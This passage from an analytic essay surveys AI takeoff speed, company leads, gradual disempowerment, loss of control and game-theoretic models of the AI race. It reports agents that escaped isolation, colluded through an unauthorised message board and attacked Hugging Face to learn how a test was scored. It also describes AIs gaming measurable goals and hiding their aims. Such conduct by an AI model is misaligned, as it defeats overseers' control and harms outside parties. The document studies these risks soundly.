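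The leading companies are closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's index in October with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, up from 157 for a Google model released in early September. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, a gap of 8 points corresponded to about four months, so at that rate Google was about six weeks behind. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At the same rate, that put Anthropic about two and a half months ahead of October's best models.

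All these figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company waits six months to release a model, outsiders will underestimate its progress by six months. But its rivals hold models back too, so the real gap could be longer or shorter than the public one.

Leads of six weeks to ten months are short compared with a five-year takeoff, which several developers would probably go through together, but long compared with a takeoff of a few weeks. Predicting whether there will be a single winner therefore requires an estimate of takeoff speed as well as data on leads.

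### Stealing a lead

A rival could also erase a lead overnight by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework that grades AI companies' security from 1 to 5. Level 5 companies can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. Experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could raise them to level 4 or 5. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own model on a better model's answers and requires only ordinary paid access to the better model. A state that could do neither might sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres.

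Chips are much harder to copy. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If these shares are a fair guide, a Chinese developer that stole the best American model could run only about a seventh as many copies. That would be enough to break into a few networks, but in a takeoff powered by millions of AI researchers, the country with more chips could start from the same model and still pull ahead. Theft therefore makes a permanent lead in software unlikely, but does much less to prevent a lead based on hardware.

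### Leads that feed themselves

A small lead can become permanent without any intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies. The economy with better AI uses it more widely, learns from that use how to improve it, and spends the profits on more hardware. The follower narrows the gap by imitating and investing.

A much simpler calculation shows why the result can go either way. Suppose that each year the leader's advantage grows by a fraction a because it feeds on itself, and shrinks by a fraction d because rivals copy it:

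next year's lead = this year's lead × (1 + a − d).

If a is 0.3 and d is 0.5, a lead of 10 per cent falls to about 3 per cent in five years. If a is 0.5 and d is 0.3, the same lead grows to 25 per cent in five years and 62 per cent in ten. The lead starts to grow when a overtakes d, which could happen well before AGI, well after it or never.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, the follower caught up, and in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. The follower could do most to change the result while the gap was still small. It could often delay or prevent dominance that came from use and investment, but it could seldom stop an intelligence explosion that had already begun. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that no developer, including the winner of the race, ever loses control of it.

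### Will rival AI systems stay rivals?

Having several developers doesn't guarantee several independent powers. In a comment on his own correction, Kokotajlo imagines powerful AI systems from different owners joining a new coalition "in which AIs call the shots instead of humans". He compares this to a coup or a revolution. People would lose control all at once, even though nobody had a decisive advantage beforehand.

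AI systems may be good at this kind of cooperation. Tomašev and colleagues point out that such systems can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of a single model, which makes conflict among them less likely. If that model has a hidden fault, every copy shares it. Some agents have already cooperated against people's wishes. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But those agents all belonged to one company. Systems that competitors had trained for different purposes would have less in common, and one of them might gain more by exposing a plot than by joining it. Using one company's model to monitor another's should therefore be safer than having a model monitor its own copies.

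Even without a coalition, a multipolar world puts dangerous abilities in more hands. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working out the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users. If each actor with some much more destructive ability had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it, by accident or on purpose, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 per cent with ten independent actors and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Such a world may not stay multipolar for long, because frightened governments would have a strong reason to put someone in charge.

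### When each system does its job

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) that humanity could die out even if no company pulls ahead and no AI systems conspire. He also argues that making individual systems safe may not be enough to prevent this.

In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without anyone else. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it almost impossible to convince a court that they are doing harm. Even their own boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve humanity. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies keep producing and gradually use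 up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand regular reports, but countries with strict rules lose business to those with loose ones. The ending stays the same because competition pushes towards it, whoever takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins. It can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Critch therefore wants to weaken the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safe.

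A weak point in Critch's story is that its AI systems are not really obedient. The companies use up their shareholders' drinking water because their training gave them opaque objectives that conflict with human survival. A company whose AI truly served its shareholders would automate and trade just as eagerly, but it would not use up their water.

His argument is stronger when the harm falls mostly on other people. Suppose society consists of the owners of a thousand companies, and each company can earn $10 million by draining a river. Draining a river costs society $50 million, but the company's owners bear only a thousandth of that, or $50,000. An AI that faithfully serves those owners will recommend draining the river. If all thousand companies follow the same advice, each company's owners gain $10 million and lose $50 million.

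People already use laws to deal with problems like this, and obedient AI could help write and enforce them. That would work only if governments could still regulate companies that act much faster than officials and can move to the country with the weakest rules.

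## Can people lose control without a single crossing?

In Critch's story, companies push people aside without any moment at which an AI takes over. Two other accounts explain in more detail how people could lose control gradually. Christiano describes AI systems that pursue what people can measure instead of what they want, until nobody can correct the systems. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors describe systems that may do exactly what their users ask, in a society that slowly stops needing people.

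### Reported crimes and actual crimes

It is much easier to train an AI to improve a number than to improve what the number stands for. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, bases his first story on that difference:

1. People give AI measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, higher profits or higher reported satisfaction with life.
2. This works well at first, because the easiest way to improve the number is usually to improve the thing itself.
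3. As AI becomes more capable, it finds other ways to improve the number.
4. People correct the worst cases, but they increasingly rely on AI to tell them how things are going, and its reports have the same fault.
5. Eventually so many capable systems are working to keep the numbers up that people can no longer understand what has gone wrong, let alone fix it.

Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. An AI that runs the police could lower the official figure by catching more burglars, or by making reporting so tedious that most victims give up. If burglaries rise to 1,200 but victims report only a quarter of them, the official figure falls from 500 to 300, which looks to the mayor like a 40 per cent improvement.

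Christiano's second story adds systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would behave well in training because good behavior leads to wider use, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Companies, armies and governments might end up running many of these systems. People would catch and replace the clumsy ones, leaving those that hide their aims better. Then a war, a disaster or a large cyberattack would make many of them fail at once, leaving people with no backup.

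Both stories depend on people being unable to take the work back from AI. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared handing over so much work to hiring 100 billion employees. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees would be strong enough to stop anyone from firing them.

Once an AI takes over a job, people could lose the ability to do it themselves without noticing. Suppose running a power grid by hand takes 1,000 engineers, and 2,000 know how. An AI takes over, nobody trains new engineers, and each year 10 per cent of those left retire. About 1,060 remain after six years and about 960 after seven. The operator could switch off the AI without a blackout in the sixth year but not in the eighth, though nothing unusual happened in between. The operator could still train more engineers, so the loss becomes permanent only when nobody is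 left to teach them or the AI can prevent the training.

The researcher Carl Shulman made the most serious objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. He thinks a world where people have partly lost control is unstable. If its AI is fairly well aligned, people will promptly use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they have already lost the power to undo it, they will go on to lose nearly everything. The only stable mixture he could imagine was one where some countries' AI systems seize power and other countries stay under human control.

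Christiano largely agreed about the timing. He thought an open takeover might come only about a year after things went badly wrong, and that the last chance to prevent a catastrophe would fall within that period. His gradual story is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff. It describes what people might lose before anything dramatic happens.

The two also discussed how crude the failures would be. An AI trained to produce videos people approve of might tamper with the camera, as Christiano had pointed out in earlier work. He replied that a weaker AI could probably spot early signs of tampering, so developers would learn to prevent it. He expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and thought that if they failed, they would most likely have come close. In that case, the videos would be genuine and look fine, but the underlying problem would be too complicated for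 anyone to see.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, so they have to keep people fed, educated and fairly cooperative, whatever their leaders prefer. People easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because no society has ever been without it.

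| | Why it needs people now | What could change as AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Pay for labour is about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent | People earn less, so companies have less reason to make what they want |
| State | Citizens pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army | A government can fund itself and enforce its orders without public support |
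| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI can invent and spread ideas, including ones that ruin people |

The process has roughly five steps:

1. AI does a job better or more cheaply than people, so companies and governments use it. Those that refuse lose out to those that don't.
2. People stop training for work they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace.
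3. Strikes, boycotts and votes lose their force as institutions depend less on the people behind them.
4. Those who profit use their money and influence to weaken the remaining laws and customs that protect human jobs and decisions.
5. People can no longer command resources or change outcomes. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities.

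Nobody has to plan any of this. Kulveit and colleagues compare the later stages to states that live on oil revenue, which need little from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Human soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not face that risk.

The early stages of losing control could look like success. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while, then collapse before AI has automated everything. A government that used wages as its warning sign would therefore see no warning until quite late. Even after wages collapsed, total output could keep growing while less and less of it went to anything people wanted.

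Some gradual accounts still include a decisive event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. The event would later look like the cause, although a healthier society would have survived it.

### Wouldn't people stop it?

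In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice they were losing control, act, and still fail to stop it, because each remedy relies on another institution under the same pressure. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that doesn't depend on them. If it also polices AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what they read and believe. A country that limits its use of AI to avoid this may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps. They also suggest building AI delegates to represent people's interests, but say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

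Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. In the account, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight over new technologies. People also act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the AI could cause one. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity, and thinks it could send history in a direction that neither technologists nor gradualists predict.

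He is right that nobody has shown resistance would fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they only list ways it could backfire, without estimating how likely these are. Whether resistance works depends largely on when it happens. A general strike stops the economy if people do most of the work, but the government may barely notice one if they do only a fiftieth of it. So opposition could succeed easily at an early stage and be hopeless later, even if people were equally angry both times.

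Shulman's objection applies here too. If ordinary people had loyal and very capable AI advisers, the advisers should warn them that they were losing power and help them organise. *Gradual Disempowerment* is less convincing if everyone has such an adviser, unless competition prevents people from acting on the advice. For example, a company's AI may correctly tell its directors that all companies would be better off keeping people in charge, but that any company doing so alone would go bankrupt.

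### Capability, knowledge and access

In the gradual accounts, people hand AI the access it needs. In a sudden catastrophe, an AI would have to gain that access quickly or already have it. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out a chain of conditions that would together be enough for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks:

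1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or can get it quickly.
3. It can quickly turn that knowledge into access to something that could do catastrophic damage.
4. That knowledge and access make it competent to cause the catastrophe.
5. Its competence is put to harmful use quickly, whether by the AI itself or by someone directing it.

Luuk calls access "control", meaning all the actions an AI can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical reach. Competence follows from having enough knowledge and access, so it is not a separate condition. The threshold picture focuses on knowledge, but a superintelligence that couldn't act on the world or communicate with anyone would have almost no effect.

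People can lose control even when these conditions aren't all met. An AI that takes years to gain access doesn't meet the conditions for a fast catastrophe, but it may still cause a slow one. Great damage also doesn't require high intelligence. Luuk points to rulers of ordinary ability who inherited powerful states and did enormous harm. A mediocre AI that controls a power grid could be more dangerous than a brilliant one that only answers questions about it.

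Luuk also simulates how much intelligence speeds up the search for new knowledge. His simulated researchers choose ideas to test, and each test takes the same time whoever runs it. If a share r of the ideas are useful, and a researcher knowingly picks a useful one with probability β and otherwise picks at random, then

chance that the next test succeeds = β + (1 − β) × r.

The table compares a superintelligent researcher, with β at 0.9, and an ordinary one, with β at 0.1.

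| Share of ideas that are useful | Superintelligent researcher's chance | Ordinary researcher's chance | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | None |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 90% | 11% | 8.3 times |

The advantage can never exceed nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however hard the problem is. Slow tests also delay even a perfect researcher, who needed about 900 units of time in a simulated physical field and about 9 in software, where each test was a hundred times faster.

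Compulsory approvals reduced the advantage further, from 8.6 times to 2.8 in software. For example, if a superintelligent researcher needs 10 days for a project and an ordinary one needs 90, adding the same 30 days of approvals to both gives 40 and 120 days, so a ninefold advantage becomes threefold.

The limit of nine depends on the values Luuk chose and on his assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test. But a better scientist can often design a quicker experiment or work out the answer from old data. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how fast a real superintelligence would learn. His point about access doesn't depend on the simulation, because even an AI that knows everything needs some way to act.

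One reply is that every complex system has a flaw, and a superintelligence will find it. Luuk accepts that if this is true, restricting access won't work and alignment is the only defence. But he doubts that superintelligence alone would be enough, because the AI would also have to reach the flaw and exploit it before the defenders responded. He wants the most dangerous actions to require approval from several people or a physical key. Such barriers protect least in software, where an AI can run tests and gain access at computer speed. Companies also have commercial reasons to give their agents broad access and to remove approvals that slow them down, which is the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

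### Seven hundred agents

People can also lose control briefly and in part. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the answers.

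Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The agents got around their isolation and attacked an outside company, so for a time OpenAI was not reliably directing them. That is enough under the EU's Code of Practice, but not under the International AI Safety Report's definition, since people still had a clear path to regaining control. People could see what had gone wrong without deciding whether the agents were AGI.

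In Luuk's terms, the agents had enough knowledge and access to break into a company, but there is no sign that they could reach anything capable of causing a catastrophe. METR's findings are good evidence that hundreds of agents can work together in ways their developer has not authorised, well before any agreed AGI threshold. They are much weaker evidence that people are on the way to losing control permanently, since the agents' apparent aim was narrow and their developer had the chance to learn from the failure.

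### Options that disappear early

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people have to make some decisions before superintelligence arrives, because afterwards they will no longer have the same choices. Many people who expect superintelligence instead think everything depends on alignment. In their view, AI takes over if developers fail at it, and AI can solve the remaining problems if they succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this all-or-nothing view but accept that many problems can wait. For example, there may be little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster.

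The clearest example is a seizure of power by people, in which nearly everyone loses control even though the AI never disobeys its owners. A small group might use AI of only intermediate ability to take over a country, and the superintelligence that arrived later would then obey that group. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than an AI takeover, because an AI with willing human helpers starts with their money, offices and weapons. The group could also keep a copy of a perfectly loyal model and continually replace its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that none of its AI officials or soldiers ever changed sides.

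Other choices could disappear with much less drama:

| What people can still do | Why they may lose the chance |
|---|---|
| Set limits on autonomous weapons | Today's laws and norms may shape how large drone armies become |
| Agree on how to divide up space | Countries will probably make major new agreements by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years |
| Build new international institutions | Negotiations can take years, and superintelligence might not speed them up much |
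| Choose responsible leaders | Political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years, so whoever is in office when superintelligence arrives may be hard to replace |
| Agree to share power after a race | A country that knows it has won has no reason to sign |

Two rivals can both gain by agreeing to share resources before a race is decided, but the winner may refuse the same deal afterwards. Suppose one country has a 20 per cent chance of winning a race for all the world's resources, and its rival has an 80 per cent chance. Suppose also that extra resources matter less the more a country has, so that a share is worth the square root of its percentage. For the weaker country, a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth √20, or about 4.5, while its gamble is worth 0.2 × √100, or 2. For the stronger country, a guaranteed 80 per cent is worth about 8.9, while its gamble is worth 8. Both gain by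 agreeing in advance to divide the resources 20 to 80. Once the stronger country has won, it refuses that split, because keeping everything is worth 10 and sharing is worth 8.9.

On this view there are many points of no return, each for a different decision, and people could pass several of them while still firmly in control of their AI. Some would be less final than they look. Governments can renegotiate a bad treaty on space, for example, unless someone has already used it to gain an overwhelming advantage. A successful coup backed by an automated army would be much harder to reverse.

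### Is the intelligence explosion the wrong question?

The economics writer Noah Smith complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether an intelligence explosion through recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) is increasingly sceptical that this is the right debate. He had already written in February, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, that humanity's destiny was mostly out of its hands. That post begins with his pet rabbit accidentally biting his finger, but a tiger, he writes, would have killed him. By that reasoning, the danger comes from how powerful AI is, regardless of how slowly it gained that power.

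Both accounts of gradual loss support Smith's doubt, because neither requires an intelligence explosion. If AI research has steeply diminishing returns, one route to disaster is less likely, but a grid operator could still stop employing engineers, and a government could still stop needing taxpayers.

An explosion would still matter a great deal, because it would leave people less time to notice and respond, and could remove them from the process. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck in most work, and thinks this is good. He argues that they don't need to check every task if the process as a whole gives them enough chances to oversee it. But he thinks they could lose those chances with fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. He considers this a more important and practical target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing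 power a developer uses.

Two days before Smith's post appeared, Mowshowitz answered the worry that a gradual loss of control leaves nothing definite to prevent. He finds the idea of a point of no return useful even if no single moment is decisive. He separates it from several events that people often confuse with it, including AI taking over AI research, a visible AI takeover and everyone's death. People could pass the point of no return long before a visible takeover.

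People can plan around a blurred point of no return by acting before its earliest plausible date. In the power grid example, people could reasonably disagree about whether the operator lost its last chance to retrain engineers in year ten or year fifteen. They would still agree that it had a chance in year three, and that acting then was much safer than waiting to settle the argument. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could pass its own point of no return in 2027, though he considers this unlikely. He therefore rejects any plan that needs more time than that, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

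## Does a threshold make racing rational or self-defeating?

An AI company that thinks a point of no return may be close can race to get there first or try to keep anyone from getting there. People use the threshold picture to argue for both. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when each conclusion follows.

### A race to build the first AI

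*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

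Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while a weaker team has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.2. The weaker team wins by 0.5 to 0.3, and its AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely, so a high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

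Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself, they all choose

safety = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Doubling either the number of teams or their enmity therefore halves the safety level, unless it was already at the maximum. The table shows the chance of disaster under the model's formulas, with µ set to 1.

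| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity and extra teams predictably make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, information about capabilities does too. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. Against a bitter rival (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead has a safety level of only 0.2, while a leader that is a full point ahead can be perfectly safe.

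Adding teams occasionally reduces the risk of disaster. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. This is because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to take risks with safety.

AI companies probably fall between the last two columns. They can compare their public models, which are often only weeks apart, but they don't know exactly what their rivals have yet to release.

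Armstrong and colleagues assume a threshold. In their model, the first AI is extremely powerful, the race ends when a team builds it, and only the winner's carelessness matters. The model leaves out anything that might happen earlier, such as careless teams having accidents or careful teams winning customers. It shows how teams might behave if they faced a threshold, but it gives no reason to believe that one exists.

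### Two firms and a prize of 100

A simpler game shows how much the threshold matters. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each can expect 50. If one rushes while the other is careful, it wins 80 per cent of the time. Each firm that rushes also adds an independent 10 per cent risk of a disaster in which both lose everything.

A firm that rushes alone can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72, and its careful rival can expect 0.9 × 20 = 18. If both rush, they avoid disaster 81 per cent of the time, so each can expect 40.5. Rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 72 is more than 50 and 40.5 is more than 18. But when both rush, each can expect less than if both had been careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

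The other rows of the table change the prize or the risk.

| What a firm gets by rushing alone, if there is no disaster | Risk added by each rushing firm | Both careful | Rush against a careful rival | Careful against a rushing rival | Both rush | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of the whole prize | 10% | 50 | 72 | 18 | 40.5 | Rush |
| 54% of a shared market | 10% | 50 | 48.6 | 41.4 | 40.5 | Be careful |
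| 54% of a shared market | 1% | 50 | 53.5 | 45.5 | 49 | Rush |
| 80% chance of the whole prize | 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 12.5 | Match the rival |

In the second row there is no finish line, and rushing only shifts market share from 50–50 to 54–46. Care is now the better choice whatever the rival does. But in the third row, where the risk is only 1 per cent, rushing is again the better choice.

More generally, if a firm that rushes alone can expect a share of w per cent and each rushing firm adds a risk of q, rushing pays

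- against a careful rival when w > 50 / (1 − q)
- against a rushing rival when w > 50 × (1 + q).

At a risk of 10 per cent, w has to be above about 55 or 56, but at 1 per cent, 51 is enough. A firm that thinks its shortcuts are almost harmless will therefore take them for one extra point of market share, so firms can have reason to race even without a threshold.

The last row is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to be careful if the other is careful and to rush if the other rushes. Here a firm should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 20 per cent likely to be careful too. If the rival is already rushing, a firm that rushes too raises its own expected payoff from 10 to 12.5 but halves the chance of avoiding disaster, from 50 to 25 per cent.

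The table counts only what the firms gain or lose. If a disaster would cost everyone else 10,000, a firm that rushes alone in the third row gains about 3.5 and imposes an expected loss of 100 on outsiders. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this kind of harm with a 2018 recall of Volkswagen cars for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as buyers. The threat of lawsuits can deter rushing only up to a point, because a firm worth 100 cannot pay damages of 10,000.

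### Racing because the winner dominates

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the usual case for why states should race rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who controls it, and some rival is racing or will race. A company can make nearly the same argument by citing its own good intentions instead of national security. It can say that if someone is going to build AGI anyway, a careful company should do it.

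*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which a self-interested state would race to build superintelligence. The United States thinks that a superintelligence it built would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, so it goes ahead, although this puts everyone's survival at risk.

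The company version works only if joining the race doesn't make rivals more reckless. Suppose a careful company's AI would carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster and its rival's would carry a 20 per cent risk. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But if the rival responds by cutting corners until its own risk is 30 per cent, the overall risk returns to 20 per cent. If the careful company then cuts any corners too, the overall risk will be higher than if it had stayed out.

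Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country that races may persuade its rivals that racing is necessary. In 2025 they thought states had not yet begun a real race to AGI, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models openly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The leading companies are clearly competing hard for first place, which makes it less believable that a careful company could join them without changing how the others behave.

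*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumption used to justify racing to superintelligence also makes racing more dangerous. According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage only if capabilities advanced very quickly, since rivals could match or disrupt a gradual rise. But such a rapid advance would leave very little time to develop new ways of controlling the AI, and an AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control.

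Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could overpower their own country as well as its enemies. A company's own government would therefore have as much reason as its competitors to fear its victory. A company that openly raced for domination would give the government a reason to take it over.

Katzke and Futerman show that nobody can consistently expect a prize like this with only the risks of an ordinary product, but they do not show that racing is always a mistake. In the two-firm game, a firm that is certain to win if it alone rushes does better by rushing against a careful rival whenever the risk is below 50 per cent. A company can consistently expect a sudden leap and also think alignment is easy enough to put the risk at 5 per cent. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so the dispute with such a company is over whether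 its 5 per cent estimate is right.

### How bad would a disaster have to be?

In the two-firm game, a disaster costs the firms nothing beyond the prize. It could also kill the people who run them. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, works out how this changes the game. If nobody builds superintelligence, neither side gains or loses anything. If winning is worth W and a disaster costs D, a side that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too when

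chance of disaster > W / (W + D).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster has to be above 50 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, the chance has to be above 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 1 per cent. The harm of losing to the rival doesn't appear in the formula, because a rival that holds back cannot win. Fear of losing matters only when a side doubts that its rival will hold back.

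Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which a pause is temporary, so each state may still win later. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster. Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable states, when capability largely determines who wins:

| What the loser keeps, as a share of the value of winning | How bad a disaster must be for both to keep a joint pause | How bad it must be for one to pause while the other races |
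|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | 8.9 times |
| 30% | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |

A smaller prize for coming first makes a pause much easier to maintain. If one state is well ahead, the leader may choose to pause because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind races because it has no other way to catch up. The same could happen between companies, so a responsible leader might not be enough to prevent a race.

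For companies, the answer depends largely on whose losses count. A firm that cares only about profit can lose no more than everything it owns, so human extinction would be no worse for it than bankruptcy. But its executives would die too, and most of them presumably care about that. Askell and colleagues assume in much of their analysis that companies care only about profit, but they use this assumption as a worst case. They don't believe it is true, and they warn that treating companies this way could help make it true.

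The numbers in such games can easily decide the answer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma and revise it as their argument proceeds:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
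| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With the final numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. With the numbers in the row above, racing is at least as good as holding back, however much the state trusts its rival. The case for holding back therefore depends mostly on the last change, which reflects benefits such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, and they take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to.

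### Stopping because the winner loses control

If everyone knew that crossing the threshold meant certain loss of control, no firm would have a reason to race. A firm that rushed alone would get nothing, while two careful firms would get 50 each, so an agreement to stop would hardly need enforcing.

People disagree about the risk, and one optimistic firm can start a race that neither firm would join if both knew the true risk. In the last row of the two-firm game, each rushing firm adds a 50 per cent risk, and both firms do best by being careful together. Suppose one firm wrongly believes the risk is 10 per cent. By its own calculation the first row applies, so it rushes whatever its rival does. The other firm knows the true risk, but with its rival rushing, it expects 12.5 from rushing and only 10 from being careful, so it rushes too. To prevent this, companies need evidence that convinces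 the most optimistic of them, or rules that apply to it whatever it believes.

An agreement to stop is also easier to keep while AGI still seems far away. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyses a repeated race between two countries. The paper defines AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, and the game ends when one country develops it. In each round before then, each country chooses whether to accelerate and benefits from the AI it already has.

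The same calculation works for two companies. Suppose developing AGI first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful company has a 20 per cent chance of beating one that rushes. If either rushes, both eventually suffer an expected loss of 10. In a single contest, rushing alone raises a company's expected prize by 0.3 × 80 = 24, which exceeds the expected loss of 10, so both rush.

Now let the contest last for years. Each company earns 10 a year if both are careful and 9 if both rush, while a company that rushes alone earns 12. If either of them ever rushes, both will rush from the next year on. The best choice then depends on how likely AGI is to arrive in any given year:

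| Chance that AGI arrives each year | Better choice | Advantage over the other choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay careful | 14 |
| 40% | About equal | About 0 |
| 90% | Rush | 12 |

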